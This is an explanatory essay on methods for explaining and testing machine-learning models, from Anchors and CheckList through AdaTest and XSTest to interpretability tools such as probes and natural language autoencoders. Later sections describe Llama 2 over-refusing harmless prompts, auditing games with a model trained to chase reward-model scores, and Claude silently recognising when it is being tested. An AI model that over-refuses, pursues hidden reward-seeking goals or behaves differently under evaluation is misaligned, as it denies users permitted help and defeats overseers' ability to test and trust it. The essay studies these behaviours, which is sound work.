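*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced LIME's weights with an if-then rule. For the first review, the rule is that if a text contains both "not" and "bad", the model will call it positive. Such a rule is an anchor if the prediction almost never changes when the rule's condition is met, whatever else the text contains. If a review lacks either word, the reader knows the rule doesn't cover it.

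Formally, a rule A that holds for the input x is an anchor if

prec(A) = Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z ) ≥ τ

Here f is the model, z is a random perturbed input and τ is the required precision, which the researchers set at 95%. The rule's coverage is the chance that it holds for a random perturbed input:

cov(A) = Pr( A holds for z )

A rule that lists every word of the review has perfect precision but covers almost no other reviews. The method therefore looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough.

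An input with 20 features has about a million possible rules, so the software builds rules up one condition at a time:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which holds for every input.
2. It makes new candidates by adding one of the input's features to each rule it has kept.
3. It runs the model on perturbed inputs that satisfy each candidate, to estimate the candidate's precision. It spends most of these runs on close contests, and stops when it is confident that it has found the best candidates to within 10 percentage points.
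4. It keeps the ten best and returns to step 2. It drops any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far, because adding a condition can never widen a rule.
5. When no candidates remain, it returns the anchor with the highest coverage.

Suppose the model gives a positive rating to 60% of the copies that keep "not", 20% of those that keep "bad", and 97% of those that keep both. Neither word is enough alone, but together they form an anchor, which captures the joint effect that LIME's linear formula had no term for. Finding an anchor took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

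The method also works on tables. For a boosted-tree model of LendingClub loans, one anchor was that the model predicts a bad loan whenever the applicant's FICO score, a common US credit score, is 649 or less. An applicant with a score of 620 learns from this that changing her other details would rarely help, but not whether a score of 660 would be enough, because an anchor describes only what keeps a prediction the same.

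### Fewer guesses, fewer mistakes

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw explanations of a model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. The researchers asked them to answer only when they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". These are the results after a single explanation:

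| Task | Answered, with LIME | Right when they answered, with LIME | Answered, with an anchor | Right when they answered, with an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 89% | 68% | 43% | 100% |
| Re-arrest after prison | 55% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
| Questions about a first image | 72% | 58% | 32% | 93% |
| Questions about a second image | 54% | 76% | 27% | 99% |

Students with anchors made few mistakes and took a third to two thirds as long, but answered far fewer questions. On the income task, students with LIME were right in about 61% of all cases and wrong in about 28%, while students with anchors were right in 43% and never wrong. Anchors are the better choice when a wrong guess is worse than no guess.

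The advantage was less consistent after a second explanation. On the income task, students were then right 90% of the time with LIME and 87% with anchors. On the re-arrest task, they were right 73% of the time with LIME and 96% with anchors. Anchors was also among the four methods that brought no clear improvement in Hase and Bansal's later experiment.

Anchors makes clear which inputs an explanation covers, which LIME does not, but it still depends on how the software generates the perturbed inputs. The 95% precision applies to those inputs, not to real cases. For tables, the software keeps the values named in the rule and copies the rest from another person's row, which can again produce a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. For photographs, it covers everything outside the rule with a different picture, and Ribeiro and colleagues call the results bizarre. A company that built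 a model to treat artificial inputs differently could probably make Anchors give misleading explanations too.

Anchors also become unwieldy near the point where a decision changes. A model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his race, sex and marital status. A reader could learn little from it except that the case was close. Borderline applicants probably have the most reason to ask a bank for an explanation, but they would get the least useful rules.

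### Same meaning, different answer

An explanation starts from a prediction that someone has chosen to examine. If the prediction is right and the reasons look sensible, that person won't learn that a trivial change of wording would have made it wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) searched for such changes in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. When they asked one model about the "color" of a tray in an image, it gave the correct answer, pink, but when they spelled the word "colour", it answered green.

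To find rewordings, the software translated each sentence into Portuguese and French and back. It kept the versions that a translation model scored as close in meaning, and checked whether they changed the answer. It then turned individual changes into search-and-replace rules, such as replacing "color" with "colour", and favoured rules that made many correct answers wrong and did not overlap with each other. A person rejected any rule that changed a sentence's meaning.

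Four of these rules together changed more than 10% of the image model's correct answers. In a system that answered questions about a text, adding a second question mark changed 3% of the correct answers. For example, the system gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km, but answered "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended in two question marks.

Twenty-six people with graduate training in the field also tried to write such rules. Their rules turned 3.0% of the image model's correct answers into errors, and 3.3% of the correct answers from a model that classified film reviews. The generated rules they accepted did so for 14.2% and 10.9%, and checking the generated rules took them less time than writing their own. People still had to check the software's rules, because on average the participants accepted fewer than nine of the 20 it proposed for the image model.

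Retraining on reworded examples lowered the error rate on such rewordings from 12.6% to 1.4% for the image model and from 12.6% to 3.4% for the review model, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy. Developers can therefore repair the faults these rules describe, but the models may still fail on other rewordings.

To do this, the researchers only had to know that two questions should have the same answer, and they didn't need a theory of why the model answered as it did.

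### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a general method, CheckList, on that idea and dropped explanation altogether. CheckList borrows from software engineering, where a behavioural test feeds a program chosen inputs and checks its outputs without looking at the code. Guestrin and Singh were again co-authors.

A tester fills in a grid. Each row is a capability that a language system should have, such as knowing vocabulary, coping with typing errors, recognising names, following the order of events or handling negation, and each of the three columns is a type of test. The examples below come from Google's commercial sentiment analysis system, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

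| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with known answers | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Changes something that shouldn't matter | Swapping one place name for another | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should push the output one way, or at least not the other | Adding "You are lame" must not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

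The negation test starts from a template, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". The tester supplies a list of words or phrases for each slot, for example "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. The software generates every combination, which here gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. All of them are negative, and the failure rate is the share that the system labels as something else. The software can also use a language model to find more words that fit a slot.

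Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled data. A tester can take thousands of real tweets, replace a name in each and count how often the model's output changes.

### Failures in systems on sale

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment systems in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" is not negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
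| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is not negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| Swapping a place name changes nothing | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |

These figures don't apply to today's systems. They also weren't estimates of how often a customer would get a wrong answer, because the researchers published a selection of tests with high failure rates, and real reviews rarely look like a template. But the tests show that average accuracy can hide a basic fault. Two research models correctly classified more than 91% of ordinary test sentences containing a negation, yet failed simple negation tests.

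Some failures had social consequences. A model that answered questions about short texts was told that John is not a doctor but Mary is, and was asked who the doctor was. In texts like this one, with a man named first and a woman second, it wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the sexes were reversed, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time.

To find out whether CheckList helps people who already test carefully, the researchers spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment system. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many faults it hadn't known about. The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, the researchers helped write the code, and Ribeiro worked at Microsoft.

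A second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in natural language processing, in three groups of six, spent two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Help | Tests written | Cases per test | Faults worth investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

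Most of the increase in faults found came from the list of capabilities, which needs no software. Participants rated the seriousness of their own findings, but a person who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall. No group used LIME or SHAP, so the study can't show whether people find more faults with tests than with attributions.

### A language model that writes the tests

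CheckList still depends on someone thinking of the right test. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool that uses GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, for much of that work. Ribeiro had led the work on LIME and Lundberg the work on SHAP, but AdaTest uses neither method.

A person starts with a few tests on one topic. The software shows about seven of them to GPT-3, which writes dozens of similar ones. The software then runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how badly the model fails. The person reads only the top few, keeps the valid ones, and discards any whose expected answer is wrong. The software includes the kept tests in its next request to GPT-3, so later suggestions focus more on the model's weaknesses.

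In one session, a user began with "This is not good", and Microsoft's system gave it no chance of being positive. Over several rounds, the probability rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". A user who had tried only the first sentence would have concluded that the system handled negation correctly.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation system wrongly labelled toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote tests by hand. They always worked by hand first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice explains at most a 2.5-fold increase.

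AdaTest also helps researchers repair models and find the new faults that repairs can introduce. After the researchers trained a model to label neutral statements about immigration as neutral, it also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. More testing exposed this shortcut, and more training removed it. Repeated rounds of testing and training raised accuracy on a difficult set of question pairs from 44.4% to 53.8%, whereas training once on CheckList's templates lowered it to 32.9%.

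### From hate speech to chatbots

CheckList influenced the testing of today's language models partly through work on hate speech. According to *Checking HateCheck* (2022), it inspired HateCheck, a set of tests for hate-speech detectors. HateCheck's lead author, Paul Röttger, then turned to testing chatbots. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues trace the structure of their tests to this earlier work and name Ribeiro's 2020 paper as the first to apply such tests to language systems in general.

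XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe ones, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned about illegal substances. After criticism from Röttger and colleagues and others, Meta dropped the model's standing instructions, and full refusals fell to 14% without them.

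Researchers still use XSTest. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adopted its grading criteria for a new set of safe prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of them and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026) used XSTest to test a model trained to give a fixed refusal to unsafe requests. The model refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and only 76% of the unsafe ones.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) presents AdaTest++, a direct successor to AdaTest that adds reusable prompts based on the strategies of expert auditors. *AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that other descendants of CheckList test clinical models and cover 12 types of language, and that good templates are hard to design. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) cites CheckList as part of the motivation for its approach.

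In *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, Ribeiro and Lundberg applied both methods to ChatGPT. A chatbot's answer rarely has one correct form, so they tested properties that any good answer should have, and let a language model judge some of them. They asked an email assistant to decline 60 messages politely, and it failed 53.3% of the time, mostly because it wrote no reply. When it shortened emails, it lost important information in 8.3% of cases. ChatGPT then wrote new emails resembling the failures, and the rate rose to 23.5%. They also criticised CheckList's "terrible assumption" that developers know what people will use a system for.

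Some newer tools resemble AdaTest, but there is no clear evidence that they derive from it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes software that takes a behaviour chosen by a researcher, generates scenarios and measures how often a model shows it. Petri, from the AI company Anthropic, uses one model to question another and a third to judge the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) attributes the interest in such evaluations to the cost of benchmarks and of red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Researchers facing those costs could have developed automated tests without knowing of CheckList.

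### What passing and failing can prove

A failed test proves that the model has a fault, as long as the tester's expectation is right. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test without choosing a kernel width or background data. A bank could use all three types of test on its credit model, checking that an applicant with no income and large debts gets a low estimate, that changing only an applicant's recorded sex leaves the estimate the same, and that raising only an applicant's debts never increases it.

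When a language model grades the answers, its mistakes can look like faults in the model under test. Ribeiro and Lundberg therefore want a grader that is nearly always right when it reports a failure, even if it misses some.

Passing a behavioural test proves much less than failing one. A model that passes 300 independent cases could still fail about 1% of cases of that kind, and sentences from one template are far from independent. In 2020 the commercial sentiment systems correctly rated statements such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this didn't make the systems fair, only "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Two years later, AdaTest started from tests of this kind and quickly found that Microsoft's system rated "I am a racial minority" as negative. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used language models to write new tests and found weaknesses in a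 hate-speech detector that HateCheck had missed.

Behavioural tests cannot check some properties. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) turns developers' published safety claims into tests, but notes that some claims cannot be checked from a model's answers. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests. For this reason, Anthropic made the tool's scenarios more realistic in *Petri 2.0* (2026).

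A failed test also doesn't show why the model failed. Google's system may have misread "I didn't love the food" because it ignored "didn't", because it gave "love" too much weight, or because the two words rarely appeared together in its training data. A tester can narrow this down by varying the words, but she would have to inspect the model's internals to see which computation went wrong.

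## Why input attributions reveal little about language models' goals and inner workings

When a language model fails a behavioural test, LIME or SHAP might show which words in the input affected its answer, but they can't show which computation inside the model went wrong, because both methods work only with inputs and outputs.

### Same outputs, same scores

The proof of this limit takes a few lines. Let f and h be two systems, and let x be the input to explain. The software makes perturbed inputs z₁ to zₙ, runs the system on each, and calculates the scores from the results:

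scores = A(x, f(z₁), f(z₂), …, f(zₙ))

Here A is LIME's regression or SHAP's averaging. Both use no information about the system except its outputs, so if h(z) = f(z) for every perturbed input z, A gives both systems the same scores. When the perturbed inputs are sampled at random, this holds as long as both explanations use the same draws.

Suppose two programs add pairs of two-digit numbers. One looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 possible sums. The other adds the units, carries a 1 if necessary and then adds the tens. For 47 + 38, both return 85. If each digit is a feature with a reference value of 0, SHAP scores the 4 at 40, the 7 at 7, the 3 at 30 and the 8 at 8 for both programs.

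Explaining only the tens digit of the answer, which is 8, doesn't show whether a program carries. The 4 scores 4 and the 3 scores 3. The units digits, 7 and 8, score one half each, because together they produce the remaining 1 and neither does so alone. The lookup table gets the same scores without carrying, so the halves aren't evidence of carrying.

The proof doesn't cover a few relatives of SHAP. The original TreeSHAP uses counts stored in the trees, so two trees that give the same outputs but test features in a different order can get different scores. Deep SHAP passes credit back through a network's layers, so its scores can also depend on the network's structure. But neither method describes what a branch or a layer computes. Integrated gradients needs access to the network to calculate slopes, but it gives the same scores for two networks whose outputs are always the same, because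 their slopes are the same too.

The proof also implies that if two systems get different scores from the same settings and random draws, their outputs must differ on at least one perturbed input. A developer could therefore use attributions to notice that retraining has changed a model's behaviour.

### Honest answers and rewarded answers

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her business plan is sound, and it replies that the plan will lose money. One model might give this answer because training made accuracy its goal. Another might aim for high ratings and give the same answer because its raters happened to reward accuracy on questions like hers. If the two models reply identically to every altered copy of her message, LIME and SHAP give them identical scores, so high scores for "costs" and "revenue" would not show which goal a model has.

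The difference between the two motives matters when a false answer would earn the higher rating, for example because the raters can't check it. A tester who sees only outputs needs inputs on which the two motives lead to different answers, and deleting words from one message is unlikely to produce them. Behavioural tests at least let the tester choose such inputs. SHAP scores, by the impossibility theorem, aren't guaranteed to show even how the output changes near the original message.

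Input attributions can still show evidence of a motive. Suppose a model answers accurately 90% of the time when the prompt ends with "Your answer will be graded" and 40% of the time without that sentence. The sentence would get a high score, which would be a good reason to investigate. The score wouldn't show what the motive is, because the model might only be using the sentence as a cue that the question has a definite answer.

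Black-box monitoring, which watches a model from outside, can't detect what the model knows but doesn't express. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts this among the method's structural limits, because some knowledge may never affect the outputs that anyone examines.

### A prompt of a thousand tokens

Long prompts cause practical problems even for questions that outputs could answer. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 subsets, a number with 302 digits, which is too many for an exact calculation. Sampling 10,000 subsets is possible, but if blanks replace the removed tokens and keep each copy at full length, the model would have to read ten million tokens to explain one answer.

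In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) explained models that answer questions about videos, using a sampling method from the SHAP package and treating each word and each video frame as one feature. Even so, they explained only 50 or 60 questions from each of four data sets, because whole data sets would have taken too long. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Baseline Shapley values to language models that read financial text, also lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation.

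Scoring larger features, such as sentences instead of tokens, takes less computation. A prompt of 1,000 tokens might have only 50 sentences, but a sentence's score doesn't show which word in it mattered.

Meaning also depends on how words combine. A thousand tokens form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and a Shapley value combines a token's share of those joint effects into one number. Repetition makes this worse: if a prompt states the same rule in ten places and any one of them is enough, each gets a tenth of the credit, and a reader could easily conclude that none of them mattered much.

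LIME's default procedure removes about half of the distinct words from an average copy of the input. Pollard and Wray replaced missing words with blank space and missing frames with black images. Users don't write like this, and a chatbot may respond to such a prompt by guessing or by asking what the user meant, so the scores partly measure how the model responds to damaged text.

The last obstacle is that LIME and SHAP need a numerical output, such as a credit model's percentage, while a chatbot may return three paragraphs. Someone has to choose how to turn that text into a number, and different choices can produce different attribution scores. One option is the probability that the model repeats its original wording, but this falls when the model makes the same point in other words. Another is a measure of similarity between two answers, which may hardly change when a "not" reverses the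 meaning.

Pollard and Wray avoided most of this by using multiple-choice questions. They explained the logit of each answer's letter, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. When a model didn't reply with a single letter, they looked for one elsewhere in its reply. If there was none, they used the first token, so in those cases the attributions may explain a word unrelated to the answer.

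### Attribution methods built for language models

Researchers have designed methods to reduce these problems. TokenSHAP, which Horovicz and Goldshmidt presented in 2024, estimates the Shapley values of a prompt's tokens by random sampling. ContextCite estimates which passages in a supplied text an answer drew on. Like LIME, it removes parts of the text at random and fits a short linear surrogate, here to the probability of the original answer.

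SPEX and ProxySPEX search for important combinations of words as well as important single words. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and chooses perturbed inputs that let it identify those few without testing every combination. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, then extracts the important combinations from them. These methods can describe joint effects that one score per word would hide. All four methods still use only the model's outputs, so they could not distinguish the lookup table from the carrying program.

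*What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) applies Shapley's rule to the skills that an AI agent can use. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to estimate Shapley values for vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. Its method, Seq2SHAP, samples sets of tokens for many training examples, then trains a second network to predict every token's Shapley value. Someone with a new prompt can use these predictions instead of sampling again. The software shifts the predicted scores so that they add up to the correct total, but the individual scores may still be wrong, especially for a prompt unlike the training examples.

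TokenShapley, despite its similar name, uses the model's internal states, so the same-outputs proof doesn't apply to it. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), it compares the last-layer state for each word of an answer with the states for all the words in the supplied text, and divides the credit among the closest matches. But two states can be similar without one having influenced the other.

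That study also uses TokenShapley's scores to separate passages that shaped an answer from those the model didn't need. With k passages, it labels a passage as a source if its share of the total score is at least 1/k. Since the shares add up to 1, at least one passage always qualifies as a source, even if the model answered entirely from memory.

Output-based scores can show which parts of the input a model relies on. Pollard and Wray used them to compare how much six models relied on the video, the question and the answer options. In every model except VideoLLaMA3, the video contributed less than a third of the total. EgoSchema, one of the four data sets, is meant to consist of questions that people can't answer without seeing the whole video, yet the video's share there was 9% for FrozenBiLM, a model from 2022.

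That figure needs care because FrozenBiLM saw only ten frames. When Pollard and Wray averaged the scores within each type of input, the video's share rose to 31%, close to an even third. For models that take many frames, the video's share can instead be too high, because the totals add up the absolute values of the scores, so small sampling errors in 180 frames also count as contributions from the video. The broader finding is still useful to anyone who designs such tests, and a simple check is to remove the video and count how many answers change.

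Short texts can be difficult too. Dhara and Sheth, in *Beyond Accuracy: An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection*, trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments on news sites. It classified 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, though labelling every comment harmless would have achieved 92%. It missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments. In the examples they examined, SHAP gave most of the credit to a few explicit words, but its attributions were weak and spread out when the classifier missed indirect toxicity.

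Those scores may be faithful, since the classifier may react to single words. A moderator could learn from them that the classifier is likely to overlook sarcasm, but not whether the network fails to detect sarcasm or detects it in an early layer and doesn't use it later. Dhara and Sheth also relied on selected cases, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

For many everyday purposes, knowing which parts of the input an answer depended on is enough. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a contract may want to know which clause a claim came from. A developer may want to know whether a sentence hidden in a web page changed an agent's decision. Either can check by removing the highlighted passage and running the model again.

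### Scoring parts of the model instead of words

The players in Shapley's rule can also be a network's neurons or layers, and the value of a set can be the model's output when only those parts work normally. The same-outputs proof doesn't apply in this case, because the software changes the inside of the model.

Disabling parts of the two adding programs makes them easy to tell apart. Deleting the entry for 47 + 38 from the first program's lookup table makes it fail on that sum alone. Switching off the second program's carrying step makes it answer 75 to 47 + 38, but it still gets 42 + 31 right.

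Scoring a model's neurons instead of the words in its prompt raises some of the same problems. Switching off a neuron could mean setting its output to zero or to its average, and the choice can change the scores, just as the choice of background data does. A large model also has far more neurons than a prompt has words, so there is much more to score. A high score shows that a part of the model matters without showing what that part does.

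*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". The neuron's effect on the output is simpler than the list of inputs that trigger it.

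Shone and Dunlap tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Researchers have also used layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the six methods that Lundberg and Lee brought together with SHAP in 2017, to study the inside of language models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use it in an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a method that translates the activity of an intermediate layer into words. The lens uses slopes that measure how small changes in that activity would affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. The improved version fits separate slopes to different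 clusters of activity and largely discards the noisy ones. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat the result like an early finding at a lab meeting.

### Probes, learned features and descriptions in words

Work of this kind belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a neural network. It studies activations, the numbers that a network calculates between input and output. According to Shone and Dunlap, most of today's tools use learned features, directions in the space of activations, or separate models that describe activations in words. Their list covers only tools that examine a network's internals, so the absence of LIME and SHAP is not evidence of how often AI developers use them.

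| Method | What it works with | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | Outputs on perturbed inputs | Which words an answer depended on | Different mechanisms can get the same scores |
| Probe | Activations | Whether a chosen property is readable there | Someone must choose the property first |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Which learned features are active | Some concepts have no feature |
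| Natural language autoencoder | Activations | A description in words | Invented details and high cost |

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to recognise when the model is processing a false statement. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses that information, so researchers still have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes. *LatentQA* points out that a probe's output is usually one number or one token, which limits what it can capture. It proposes training a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations.

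A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Nobody has to choose the features in advance, but a person or another model has to work out what each one means.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to get readable text without choosing the questions first. They worked at Anthropic and made two modified copies of its language model Claude. The first copy turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow a close reconstruction. The researchers measured success by the share of variation that the second copy recovers:

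FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised the first copy for moving too far from that style. They also tested whether the descriptions corresponded to anything the model used.

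In one test, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" before Claude began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activity. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude no longer ended the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but LIME and SHAP offer no comparable way to test a claim about what a model is planning.

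Researchers used both input changes and descriptions of activations to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause, but the model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". LIME makes the same kind of change, and a low score for "vodka" could have ruled out the word. The descriptions of the activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

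### Audits of models with a planted goal

Researchers rarely know a model's real goals, so they can't easily check whether a tool has found them. An auditing game avoids this problem by giving a model a known goal. In a blind exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a model to pursue answers that would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate answers during training. Four other teams received the model and a sample of its training data. After an open investigation, they had to explain the root cause of one of the model's 52 odd behaviours.

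The planted goal closely resembles the second motive in the business-plan example. One odd behaviour was adding chocolate to every recipe. Attributions might show that the word "recipe" triggered the chocolate, but they couldn't show that the chocolate, the requests for tips and the broken coding conventions all served the same goal.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later test in which an automated auditor examined a similar model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. In earlier tests, some internal tools had helped the auditor succeed by leading it to the training data that had implanted the goal, but this time it had no access to that data. The auditor found the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other internal tools.

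That is a large relative gain, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. A goal that researchers plant with special training may also leave clearer or fainter traces than one that develops by accident. The announcement gives no result for an auditor with LIME or SHAP, so we don't know how they would compare.

Anthropic also used the method to check whether Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated that it recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% for a standard set of coding problems and under 1% for real conversations. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the figures indirectly. They made the tests more realistic, and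 the measured suspicion fell, as it should if the method works.

Finding that a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show how the suspicion affects its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this objection to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and safety. For each audit transcript, an investigator with internal tools looked for signs that the model had recognised a test, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the evidence connected the recognition to a concrete choice. 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

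### How reliable the internal tools are

Descriptions of activations can be wrong. According to one, a text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket", but it didn't. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation.

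Leading research teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on practical safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. He wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that work on tools that put internal activity into words was making more progress, though the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

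According to the same update, outputs alone may become less informative because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As more of the work happens internally, people who read a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. LIME and SHAP can't make up for this, since they start from the same outputs.

Others are more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the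 difference to better tools and changes in how developers build networks.

He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also conclude that neurons are predictable and easy to describe, but Cammarata worked on that study too. Shone and Dunlap's results, from a different organisation, give the idea some independent support.

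Even if he is right, a list of what each neuron does wouldn't identify a model's goals. Knowing that one neuron adds "John" and another detects the *Titanic* doesn't explain why a model puts chocolate in every recipe. Researchers would still have to work out how thousands of neurons act together across many prompts, then change some of them to test the explanation.
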